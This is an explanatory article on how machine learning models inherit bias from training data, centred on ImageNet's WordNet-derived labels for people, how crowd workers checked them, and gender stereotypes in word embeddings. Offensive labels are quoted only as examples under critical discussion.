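# Bias inherited from training data: ImageNet's labels for people and gender stereotypes in word embeddings

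## What is meant by bias inherited from training data

Bias inherited from training data is the tendency of a machine learning model to reproduce assumptions in the examples used to train it. The examples may be photographs, records of past loans or billions of words of web text. The assumptions may concern which jobs women do, or what sort of person looks like a "failure". Researchers have studied this most closely in two cases, ImageNet and word embeddings. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million web pictures sorted into some 21,800 categories, 2,832 of them for people. Word embeddings are tables that give each word a list of numbers, which software computes from the words that occur near it in text. Developers built both into many other systems before anyone closely examined either one for such assumptions.

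### Models, examples and labels

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of several categories. Developers collect examples, called training data, and a training procedure sets the parameters so that the model's outputs fit those examples, without anyone writing the rules that turn inputs into outputs.

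In supervised learning, every example comes with a label, the category that the model should learn to predict. In *Excavating AI*, an essay on the image collections behind computer vision, Crawford and Paglen describe a developer who gathers thousands of pictures each of apples and oranges, labels them, and trains a model to tell the two fruits apart in new pictures. Such a model is called a classifier.

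The fitting proceeds by small corrections. Suppose an untrained classifier assigns the label "apple" a probability of 0.1 for a picture of an apple. A loss function expresses the error as a number. The usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, here 2.30. The procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next pictures. After many rounds, the probability may be 0.9 and the loss 0.11.

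Developers keep some examples back to test the trained model. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a loan-approval system as its running example. In that system, 600 of 1,000 past applicants might be used for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test. The test exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it does not expose bad labels, because the test examples were labelled in the same way. If the labellers gave a certain kind of picture an insulting label, a classifier that repeats the insult is counted as accurate.

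Suresh and Guttag illustrate the consequences with two invented projects. A medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses too many of them in women. Adding records of more women improves its performance. A colleague builds a model that predicts applicants' suitability from their résumés and finds that it underrates women, but adding more women to the data doesn't help. The medical model improved because its original data included too few women. The hiring model was trained on ratings that people gave to earlier applicants, and more ratings from the same people only repeated their preferences.

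### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers usually start with a model that someone has already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller dataset for their own task (fine-tuning). This works for image models because the network first computes general visual features, and only its last step turns them into ImageNet's categories. A developer can replace that step and keep the rest. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a study by members of the ImageNet team, lists object detection, human activity recognition, image captioning and depth estimation among the tasks for which researchers have reused ImageNet features.

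Word embeddings are even easier to reuse, since a developer only has to download the finished table. Language models also go through pretraining, typically by learning to predict the next word of a text. The text itself contains the answers, so no one has to write labels.

People who reuse a model take on assumptions from training data they never saw. Fine-tuning may not remove these assumptions. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for studying how models develop during training, and they cite recent evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning.

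### Vectors and cosine similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point. One way to represent a word as a vector is to count how often it occurs near certain other words. Suppose that in a small collection of text, "nurse" occurs three times near "she" and once near "he". Its vector is then (3, 1). If "receptionist" occurs six times near "she" and twice near "he", its vector is (6, 2). If "engineer" occurs once near "she" and three times near "he", its vector is (1, 3).

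Straight-line distance gives an odd picture of these words. "Nurse" lies 2.83 from "engineer" and 3.16 from "receptionist", although "nurse" and "receptionist" keep "she" and "he" in exactly the same proportion. The distance is large only because "receptionist" is the more frequent word. Cosine similarity avoids this by comparing directions and ignoring lengths. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

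where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For "nurse" and "receptionist" the sum is 3×6 + 1×2 = 20, the lengths are √10 and √40, and the cosine is 20/20 = 1: the arrows point the same way. For "nurse" and "engineer" it is (3×1 + 1×3)/(√10 × √10) = 0.6. Arrows at right angles have a cosine of 0, and opposite arrows have −1.

The same formula applies to real embeddings, but unlike in this toy example, nobody chooses what the entries mean. A training procedure fits the entries to the text, typically about 300 per word, and no single entry stands for "near *she*".

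### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, an estimator is biased if its expected value differs from the true one. Writers on machine learning have added at least three other meanings of "bias", and much confusion comes from switching between them.

In its widest sense, bias is any regularity that a learner exploits. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, describe bias in this sense as prior information that is necessary for intelligent action. Their plainest example is the uncontroversial finding that word vectors for flowers are closer to those for pleasant words than word vectors for insects are.

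Other writers use "bias" only for regularities that match a social stereotype. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, define stereotypes as biases widely held among a group of people, and they asked American crowd workers whether the associations in an embedding were stereotypes in this sense. The analogy in their title came from an embedding trained on Google News. Such a stereotype can also be fairly accurate, so accuracy does not separate stereotypes from the regularities one would want a model to learn. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with female words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015.

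The narrowest sense of bias requires harm, and harm depends on use. A historian who studies old newspapers through their word vectors wants the stereotypes left in, but the same vectors could keep someone from getting an interview if they were used in software that ranks job applicants. Harm can also occur where no stereotype is involved, as when the medical model missed heart attacks. Some differences in treatment are not harmful. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical model that offers flu shots to older adults and young children first, which favours people by age but is probably justified.

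Researchers disagreed from the start about how much of this bias to try to remove. Narayanan announced his work with Caliskan and Bryson in a blog post, Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, which argued that algorithms cannot tell prejudices from innocuous associations, that "bias is meaning", and that removing bias from a model's representation of language must therefore damage meaning. The post recommended leaving the representation alone and controlling how a system acts on it. Hal Daumé III, a language processing researcher, objected in the comments that "doctor" may well correlate with maleness, but maleness is not part of the word's meaning. Bryson granted that "all bias is meaning" might go too far, but held that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use. Daumé's view implies that the male association could be removed from "doctor"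 without losing any of the word's meaning, whereas Bryson's implies that some meaning is always lost and that one has to decide whether the loss is worth it.

### Harms of representation and harms of allocation

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach proposed dividing the harms into two kinds, allocational and representational. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives the definitions that most later work repeats. Allocational harms arise when an automated system unfairly distributes resources, such as credit, or opportunities, such as jobs, between social groups. Representational harms arise when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

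ImageNet labelled a photograph of a smiling woman in a bikini "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop". This is a representational harm whether or not it leads to any decision about her. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives a current example of a harm of allocation in hiring, where language models can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects.

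According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford argued in a 2017 keynote that biases which cause representational harm are at the root of all allocative harm. Even if that is so, the amount of representational harm is a poor guide to the amount of allocative harm. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024), Cyberey, Ji and Evans had ten language models score résumés and student essays, then simulated a selection in which only the top few candidates succeed. The difference between groups' average scores, a common measure of bias, correlated with the actual gap in selection rates at 0.89 for essays but only 0.13 for résumés. Selection depends on who ranks at the very top, which an average can hide, especially when the scores are skewed, as the résumé scores were. A stereotype in word vectors is further removed from a hiring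 decision than these scores are, so it supports even weaker conclusions about who gets hired.

Blodgett and colleagues had found that researchers routinely drew such conclusions. They read 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and looked for the harm that motivated each one. The motivation was vague or missing in 16% of the papers, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern, often only a concern with system performance. Thirty papers named allocational harms as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite unfair hiring as a reason to study word vectors and then measure only the vectors. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, to draw on research outside the field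 about language and social hierarchy, and to work with the communities that the systems affect. They also wanted representational harms to count in their own right, without an imagined hiring system to justify studying them.

Papers have continued to leave "bias" undefined since Blodgett and colleagues criticized the practice. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from a decade of leading conferences and found that 155 of them, or 82%, gave no working definition of the term. This is a strict count, since 94 of the 155 did define a mathematical score. But a score doesn't specify who is worse off when it rises, which Blodgett and colleagues had wanted to know. Ghosh and Wilson also found that about 80% of the papers dealt with gender, nearly always as two categories. Some of the researchers said this was because datasets with gender labels are easy to find. Partly for that reason, gender stereotypes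 are the best-measured case of inherited bias, and findings about them may not apply to caste, disability or dialect.

### Written labels and unlabelled text

ImageNet's assumptions about people were written down in a list of categories, each with a name and a definition, so anyone who opened the list could have read that "loser" and "drug addict" were among the things a picture might show. Crawford and Paglen distinguish three layers of assumptions in such a dataset: the taxonomy as a whole (that kinds of person form a set of visual concepts), the single category (that there is such a thing as a "loser") and the labelled image (that this person is one). A critic can dispute an assumption at any of these layers, and the dataset's owners can delete the taxonomy, category or label that expresses it.

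Word embeddings have no labels to read or delete, because they learn from unlabelled text. They can associate nurses with women even if no sentence in that text says that nurses are women. The association comes from the wording of a vast number of ordinary sentences, each unobjectionable, and becomes visible only when someone measures the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues also had difficulty finding an existing method to repair embeddings, because work on fair classifiers assumed a set of individuals and a decision to make about each of them, neither of which an embedding has.

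The two cases partly overlap. ImageNet's pictures also contain patterns that no one wrote down, such as who tends to appear under a given label and which countries the photographers lived in. Those patterns have to be measured, as an embedding's do.

### From WordNet to the debates of 2016 and 2019

- 1980s: Researchers at Princeton University develop WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy.
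- 2009: ImageNet's makers present their dataset, with nouns from WordNet as its categories.
- 2012: A team from the University of Toronto wins the yearly ImageNet competition, which uses 1,000 of the categories, with a convolutional neural network. Interest in such networks surges.
- 2013 and 2014: Researchers publish word2vec and GloVe, two methods of computing word embeddings that soon come into wide use.
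- 2016: Bolukbasi and colleagues publish the programmer and homemaker analogy, together with a method for removing gender stereotypes from the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues circulate their draft, and the argument over "debiasing" begins.
- 2017: The journal *Science* prints the paper by Caliskan and colleagues. The ImageNet competition ends, after accuracy on its subset has risen from 71.8% to 97.3%.
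- 2019: Crawford and Paglen publish *Excavating AI* and ImageNet Roulette, a website that applies ImageNet's labels for people to visitors' own photographs. The ImageNet team announces that it will remove about 600,000 pictures of people. In a statement that The Art Newspaper (2019) printed that September, Crawford and Paglen welcome the step and doubt that "technical de-biasing" can settle "the deep issues at work".

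## How ImageNet got its categories for people

ImageNet's makers set out to illustrate most of the nouns in English. They took the nouns, including those for people, from a dictionary database rather than choosing categories one by one. They then fetched pictures for each noun from web search engines and paid crowd workers to pick out the pictures that fitted. This method worked well for dogs and furniture, but when the team applied it to people, every step brought in assumptions that no one had to state or defend.

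### The plan and its scale

Fei-Fei Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton, and her doctoral student Jia Deng wanted researchers in visual recognition to focus less on models and more on data. In *Where have we been?*, a set of slides on ImageNet's history, Li and Deng (2017) recall that they first considered having students check the pictures. With 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three checks per picture and two checks a second, this would have taken one person 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, working nonstop. They also considered having software do part of the sorting, but concluded that a dataset made that way could only match the best algorithms of the time. They instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

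In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) presented 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, grouped into 12 branches such as mammals, vehicles and fruit. None of the branches was for people. According to Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, the version now known as ImageNet-21K came out in autumn 2011, with 21,841 categories and about 14.2 million pictures. Its 2,832 categories for people made up 13% of the total but held only 8.3% of the pictures, or about 1.18 million. The largest of these were "gal", "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer", with more than 1,600 pictures each.

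Few researchers had reason to look at the full ImageNet's categories for people, because ImageNet-1K, the subset used in the yearly competition, had only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### Nouns from WordNet

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building WordNet by hand in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stand for one concept, such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh". Each synset has a short definition, called a gloss, and a place in a hierarchy of "is a" relations, in which a chair is a seat, a seat is a piece of furniture, and so on up to "artifact". The person subtree is everything below the synset "person". WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets, and ImageNet's makers hoped to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them.

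WordNet suited ImageNet because its synsets separate the senses of a word and go into fine detail. An earlier project had collected labels through an online game, and Deng and colleagues pointed out that nobody could tell whether a player who typed "bank" meant a river bank or a financial institution. Players also tended to type everyday words like "bird", whereas WordNet's detail allowed ImageNet to offer 147 categories of dog.

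WordNet is a dictionary, and its editors were right to include "loser" because English speakers use the word. Including it didn't describe any particular person, but using it to label a photograph makes it an accusation against whoever is in the picture. WordNet's editors also drew distinctions that are barely visible in a photograph. For example, WordNet has two synsets for "bridegroom", one for a man who has recently married and one for a man taking part in his own wedding, and ImageNet has separate pictures for each.

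In 2009 the team tried to filter out offensive words by removing every synset whose gloss described the term as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". This filter depended on what WordNet's editors had written. If they had defined a slur without noting that it was one, the synset stayed. It also stayed if the gloss was harmless but one of the synonyms was not. ImageNet's labels include all the synonyms, so the label on the woman in the bikini could include "slut". The filter also couldn't catch a word like "racist", which is not a slur but is a serious thing to call a stranger based on a photograph. Ten years later, members of the team went through the list by hand and judged more than half of the categories for people unsafe to use.

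The makers of another dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, also sent WordNet's words to image search engines, but they didn't have people check the results. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 of its pictures were labelled with the N-word, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The dataset's creators apologised and withdrew it. Although ImageNet's pictures were checked much more carefully, both datasets ended up with slurs, which suggests that the slurs came from WordNet's vocabulary.

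A category can be unsuitable without being offensive. Yang and colleagues ask how anyone could tell from a picture that a person is a philanthropist. "Philanthropist" passed this first stage because it insults nobody. The team mostly relied on crowd workers' votes to determine whether a noun could be illustrated.

### Pictures from search engines

The team searched for each synset's synonyms on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team added more queries. If a synset's gloss contained a word from its parent synset, they also searched with that word added, as in "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian as well. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset.

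Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, because search engines could not yet analyse pictures accurately and relied mostly on captions and tags. For "whippet" this was a minor problem, since workers could see whether a picture showed a whippet. For "philanthropist" the caption was the only real evidence. The person who wrote it may have known that the man in the picture gave away his fortune, but the crowd workers received the picture with a definition of the word and had to decide from his appearance.

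Search engines also favour the most distinctive pictures of a thing. ImageNet's pictures for "Bahamian" mostly show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Each picture may well show a Bahamian, but together they give a false idea of what Bahamians look like. According to Yang and colleagues, stock photography makes this worse by supplying the web with stereotyped pictures. This affects even categories that are easy to picture. Most of the mothers in ImageNet are holding children, and most of the beekeepers are with their bees.

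In the standard study of gender in image search, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google results for each of 96 occupations and had three crowd workers label the gender of the people in each picture. They dropped occupations where the labeling did not work, such as "firefighter", for which many pictures showed only dark silhouettes. For the remaining 45, they compared the share of women in the pictures with the share in American employment statistics.

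Kay and colleagues found two effects in image search results. Women were under-represented overall. In an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, about 45% of the pictures would show women (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). Occupations dominated by one gender also looked slightly more so in the search results. Both effects lower the share of women shown in mostly male occupations, while in mostly female ones they roughly cancel out. Yang and colleagues cite the study for its "exaggerated gender ratios", but this is the weaker of its two findings. Kay and colleagues called the exaggeration slight, and a model that included it fit the data better than one without it only at p = 0.06, just short of the usual standard of 0.05.

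A later and much larger study, *Online images amplify gender bias*, gives firmer evidence of exaggeration, though it compares pictures with text, not with employment figures. Across 2,986 social categories, gender associations in Google Images correlated with those in Google News text (r = 0.5), but the associations in images were more extreme for both male-typed and female-typed categories. Both studies used Google results from years after ImageNet's makers had collected their pictures, so they make a similar skew in ImageNet likely but don't measure its size.

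### Votes from crowd workers

In each task, the workers saw one category with its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and were asked to select every picture that fit the category. They were never asked what word they would have used for the person in a picture.

Since workers make mistakes, the team combined several votes on each picture. The number of votes varied because some categories are harder than others. For each category, at least ten workers voted on each picture in a first sample, and the team used these votes to calculate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two yes votes and no others gave a 0.97 probability that a picture showed a cat. For "Burmese cat" the probability was only 0.83, and a third yes vote raised it to 0.90. Workers then voted on each of the remaining pictures until the probability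 reached a fixed threshold.

An independent group checked the results and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct. Its sample came from the branches for mammals and vehicles, so the figure doesn't apply to the categories for people. Workers can all see a cat in a picture, which makes their agreement good evidence that it is there. But they can agree that a picture shows a philanthropist only because they share an idea of what philanthropists look like. The calculation uses only the workers' votes, so it gives the same result for both kinds of agreement.

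ImageNet's makers knew that some nouns cannot be illustrated. Li and Deng's slides give the figure of 40,000 concepts with the note "subject to: imageability analysis". Imageability is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The 2009 paper gives "two-year-old horse" as an example of a hard category to illustrate, and reports that for some categories no picture won a majority of votes. The team took this as a sign that the category was not visual.

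Yang and colleagues explain why this safeguard was too weak. People tend to say yes when asked whether something is in a picture, and a category stayed in the dataset as long as some of its pictures passed. With 10,000 candidates, even a low error rate lets some wrong pictures through. Suppose a picture needs three yes votes and each worker wrongly says yes 5% of the time, independently of the others. Then about one wrong picture gets through (0.05³ × 10,000). If the tendency to say yes raises the error rate to 20%, about 80 get through. The true number would be higher for a category like "philanthropist", because workers who share a stereotype make the same mistakes.

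Some workers also skipped the definition and evidently responded to the word alone. The synset "ancient" means a person who lived in ancient times, but many of its pictures show ancient objects and no people.

Asking for more votes would not have solved the problem. A stricter threshold removes pictures on which workers disagree, and for a non-visual category those are the less stereotypical ones. Yang and colleagues partly blame the Bahamian costumes on this, since workers agreed only on the most distinctive pictures. The people left under "philanthropist" would be those who best matched the workers' common idea of one, perhaps elderly people in evening dress. A classifier trained on the category would learn whatever look they shared.

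Gender may also affect which pictures people accept. Kay and colleagues showed participants eight pictures for an occupation and asked them to choose one for a business presentation. Participants were more likely to choose pictures that matched the occupation's majority gender, even after controlling for how professional or attractive the people looked. The researchers estimated that the odds of someone choosing a given picture of a man were about 1.7 times as high for an occupation that is 80% male as for one that is 20% male. But choosing the best picture is a different task from checking whether a picture qualifies, so a worker who would never choose a picture of a male nurse for a presentation might still accept it as a picture of a nurse.

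### Crawford and Paglen's argument

Yang and colleagues treat these problems as procedural faults that better filters can reduce. Crawford and Paglen argue that the problem is the attempt to classify people from pictures. They criticize all three layers of the dataset.

"Excavating AI" objects to ImageNet's taxonomy of people, which inherited from WordNet a branch that runs from "person" through "sensualist" and "bisexual" to "hermaphrodite". The essay compares this branch with the Library of Congress heading "Abnormal Sexual Relations", under which books on gay and lesbian subjects were filed until campaigners got it changed in 1972.

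"Excavating AI" uses the linguist George Lakoff's idea that some nouns are more "nouny" than others. For example, "apple" is more nouny than "light", which is more nouny than "health". Nouns also range from descriptive to judgemental. ImageNet's makers treated them all alike, as if "snob" named a visible kind of thing in the same way as "apple".

In one image, ImageNet labels a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat a "snob". Such a label makes sense only if a person's appearance shows their character, which is the idea behind physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces and bodies.

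Crawford and Paglen conclude that there is no neutral vantage point from which to build training data, so changing the demographics, deleting offensive terms or equalising skin tones is no easy fix. The premise is hard to dispute, because someone has to decide which kinds of person a dataset will recognise, and the pictures don't settle that. But some of these decisions can still be better than others. By Crawford and Paglen's own ranking of nouns, "scuba diver" is easier to defend than "snob", and the Library of Congress improved its catalogue in 1972 without making it neutral. If no taxonomy is neutral, its makers need to say what it is for. Yang and colleagues come close to this position when they write that labelling people could be justified in some cases, such as spotting swimmers to keep them safe, and that each use needs its own ethical judgement.

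The argument is most useful against categories that look harmless. Luccioni and Crawford point to "stranger", which raises the question "to whom?", and to "junior". Both words describe a relation between people, which a picture of one person can't show. A filter for offensive words would miss them. Luccioni and Crawford call the underlying mistake "automated essentialism", the belief that a person has a fixed identity visible in a photograph.

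Crawford and Paglen also object that ImageNet's makers took people's selfies and holiday photographs without their knowledge. The ImageNet project states on its website that it does not own the images' copyright and only compiles a list of web images for each synset. That statement addresses ownership, but not the fact that the people in the pictures never agreed to be labeled.

### Lyons's reply

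The most detailed reply came from Michael Lyons, a professor of image arts and science in Japan. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), he accuses Crawford and Paglen of misdescribing training sets and of violating the principle of consent that they defend. Lyons discloses that he has a personal stake because he helped create JAFFE, which Crawford and Paglen use as an example to explain how a training set is structured. JAFFE is a collection of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions.

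Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumes a fixed relationship between a person's expression and true feelings. Lyons answers that he and his colleagues took the photographs in 1996 to test a model of how humans perceive faces. They did not train an algorithm in the original study, and described the expressions as posed. JAFFE became a training set only later, when a computer vision researcher who had heard Lyons speak proposed a collaboration. Many others then used the pictures to compare classifiers.

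Lyons is convincing on this history, and Crawford and Paglen were wrong to attribute these aims to JAFFE's makers. But his account supports part of their case. He doubts that most of the engineers who use JAFFE have thought much about the psychology of emotion, and he had to veto a claim in the joint paper that the network recognised expressions better than people do. The assumption that a posed smile stands for happiness entered machine learning research through the people who reused the pictures.

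Lyons also complains that Crawford and Paglen lump together two kinds of dataset. Researchers construct some under controlled conditions, with consent and terms of use, and scrape others from the internet, where consent is uncertain or unknown. The distinction is sound, and ImageNet is one of the scraped datasets. Lyons does not defend ImageNet's labels, and he credits Crawford and Paglen with making its "bizarre and demeaning labels" widely known. Crawford and Paglen also make some small mistakes about ImageNet. For example, they say the competition subset left out the "person" category, when it contained three categories for people.

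Lyons's charge about consent is more serious. Crawford and Paglen showed JAFFE's pictures at an exhibition in Milan and at a fashion event in Paris, although the women had agreed only to non-commercial scientific use. Photographs taken by visitors and the press spread online, and a picture clearly showing one woman's face went on sale at Getty Images. Crawford had said in an interview that anyone who recognised themselves could have their picture removed. Lyons replies that consent means nothing unless people give it beforehand, the same objection Crawford and Paglen raise against ImageNet.

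Lyons is right about this as well, and it damages Crawford and Paglen's standing as critics. But "snob" is still not a visual category, and Lyons's point does not excuse the people who put it in a dataset. The reply is mostly about JAFFE, so it barely affects their argument about ImageNet.

### Histories of the dataset

Lyons and his opponents disagree about what the makers of a dataset intended. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed studying such questions systematically by asking how and why datasets were created and whose values guided the choice of data. Several of them then wrote a history of ImageNet, *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), from a close reading of the main texts about its creation and influence. They identify three ideas behind ImageNet: that more data is better, that computation can construct meaning, and that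 some of the labour behind the data can remain unseen.

The first theme helps explain why ImageNet had categories like "loser". The team wanted most of WordNet's nouns, and these were among them, so nobody had to want them in particular. When the organisers of the competition needed only 1,000 categories, they ended up with three for people. Twelve graduate students were enough for the review ten years later, so reading the list would not have been difficult. A history based on texts can't prove that a team less interested in scale would have read it in 2009, but the work involved does not seem to have been the obstacle.

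Under the voting procedure, what a word meant when applied to a person depended on whether a probability passed a threshold. For people, this probability measured only how much the workers agreed.

Li and Deng's slides thank 34 contributors, friends and advisers by name, and then thank "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers" in a single line. According to Crawford and Paglen, those workers sorted 50 pictures a minute on average, which left little more than a second for each judgment, such as whether someone looked like a philanthropist.

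## What image models learn from ImageNet's labels and pictures

The workers' quick judgements reached image models through both the labels and the visual features the models learned. A classifier can output only the labels in its taxonomy, so one trained on "snob" and "loser" will attach those words to some of the people it is shown. Training also strengthens any visual feature that helps a network fit the labels, whether it represents an edge, an object or a scene. If people of one kind often appear with a certain object, the network can learn to use their appearance to help recognise that object, even when no label mentions people.

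### ImageNet Roulette

Crawford and Paglen built ImageNet Roulette to show what happens when a classifier is trained on ImageNet's labels for people. The website ran each uploaded photograph through a face detector and passed any faces, or the whole scene if the detector found none, to a classifier trained only on the person subtree. It then returned the photograph with a box around each face and a label. Crawford and Paglen had removed proper nouns from the labels but left the insults in so that visitors would see them.

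A classifier of this kind computes a score for every category and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual formula, called softmax, gives category i with score zᵢ the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the picture shows. If a face gave the classifier no evidence for any label, each of the roughly 2,800 categories would get about 0.04%, and a tiny difference in scores would decide the top label. The taxonomy has no category for "none of these", which would be the right output for most faces.

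Training raises the probability that a classifier assigns to each picture's label. ImageNet's pictures include a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a young man with a beer labelled "alcoholic, alky, dipsomaniac". A classifier that fits these pictures well assigns these insulting labels to both people, and it will tend to assign them to strangers who look similar. A developer could suppress every label with a low probability, but the insults to which the classifier assigns high probabilities would remain.

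On the project's page, Paglen calls *ImageNet Roulette* a "provocation". He has since taken the website down, and the work now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries. It showed how a classifier trained on the labels behaves, but not how often people encountered those labels in ordinary software.

Most published research used ImageNet-1K, whose three categories for people include no insults. But developers have also pretrained models on the full dataset, which includes the label "loser", as Google did with versions of its Vision Transformer in 2020. Fine-tuning such a model removes that label from its outputs but leaves features that training adjusted to tell "losers" from other people. It is unclear how much these features affect later tasks, because the main experiments on inherited bias used ImageNet-1K or other collections.

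### Skin colour and basketballs

People also appear in many of ImageNet-1K's pictures of objects, holding, wearing or standing next to them. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) examined what a ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, had learned about the object category "basketball".

Stock and Cisse first looked for the pictures that the network classified most and least securely. They changed each picture's pixels in steps too small for a person to notice, each calculated to raise the loss. If the network still gave the right label after ten steps, the picture counted as a "prototype" of the category. If one step changed the label, it counted as a "criticism", an example that fits the category badly. They then inspected a small selection of both.

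| "Basketball" pictures | With at least one Black person | With at least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

They also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network labelled every picture of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels.

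This happened even though the training pictures for the category were balanced. Stock and Cisse call the cause unclear, but suggest that Black people may be more common under "basketball" than under other labels, which would be enough to explain the result. If, for example, Black people appear in 53% of basketball pictures and 5% of all others, and white people appear in 55% and 30%, then the presence of a Black person multiplies the odds of "basketball" by 10.6, and the presence of a white person by only 1.8. A network that has to separate 1,000 categories can reduce its loss by using this difference, and balancing the basketball pictures alone doesn't remove it.

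The same mechanism also produces harmless mistakes. For example, the network often labelled a blue sky with street lamps "traffic light". It also often labelled Asian people dressed in red "ping-pong ball", which is less harmless.

Stock and Cisse chose the photograph pairs themselves, so their results show that such errors occur but not how common they are. The usual accuracy test did not reveal that the network linked basketball to skin colour. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 22.7%, and it fell to 9.5%, a very good result, when Stock and Cisse also accepted any label that at least four out of five crowd workers found relevant to the picture.

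### Bridegrooms and bars of soap

A network can also learn too little about people and things that its training pictures seldom show. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced pictures in the full ImageNet to their countries of origin. Of the pictures they could locate, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. These figures are approximate because many pictures could not be traced, but the imbalance is far too large to be explained by which pictures were located.

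To test the consequences, Shankar and colleagues asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K often labelled these men "chain mail", a kind of armour, and labelled others "academic gown" or "vestment". The researchers then computed which parts of the pictures had most influenced these outputs. They expected it to be the clothes, but the method highlighted the face in every case they examined. They offer no explanation, and such methods are too rough to settle whether the network had associated the men's faces with armour.

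A second classifier, trained on Google's Open Images dataset, gave the label "bridegroom" consistently high probabilities for pictures of American bridegrooms, but its probabilities for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. Shankar and colleagues had used another classifier to find these pictures on the web, so the test probably left out the pictures that were hardest to recognise. The true gap may therefore be wider.

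The problem extends to household objects. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and a network trained on public data. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection that shows household items from 264 homes in 54 countries and lists each family's monthly income. American annotators judged whether any of a system's top five labels was right. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Microsoft's service labeled a picture of soap in a Nepalese home "food, cheese, bread, cake, sandwich".

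DeVries and colleagues blame the geographic distribution of the training pictures and the habit of collecting them with English words. When they searched the photo site Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures. ImageNet's makers translated their queries into other languages but not Hindi, and they always started from an English noun, so they had no query for things without an English name.

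Some of the gap comes from how the test labels items. Dollar Street names certain items by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a clay pot that keeps food cool, and a system that outputs "pot" is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabelled the collection with descriptions of what the items are for. The commercial services' training data is also unknown, so DeVries and colleagues' results are more about web pictures in general than about ImageNet.

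### Training without labels

All these classifiers learned from labels, so the labels could have caused their biases. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested this with two networks that had learned from ImageNet-1K's 1.2 million pictures without any labels. OpenAI's iGPT learned to predict each pixel of a picture from the pixels before it. Google's SimCLRv2 learned to give similar vectors to two versions of the same picture after they had been cropped, recoloured or blurred.

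Both tasks reward a network for learning what usually appears together, though neither is defined in terms of men, women or jobs. If most of the men in the training pictures wear suits, a network that has processed a man's face will predict the pixels below it more accurately by giving a suit a higher probability.

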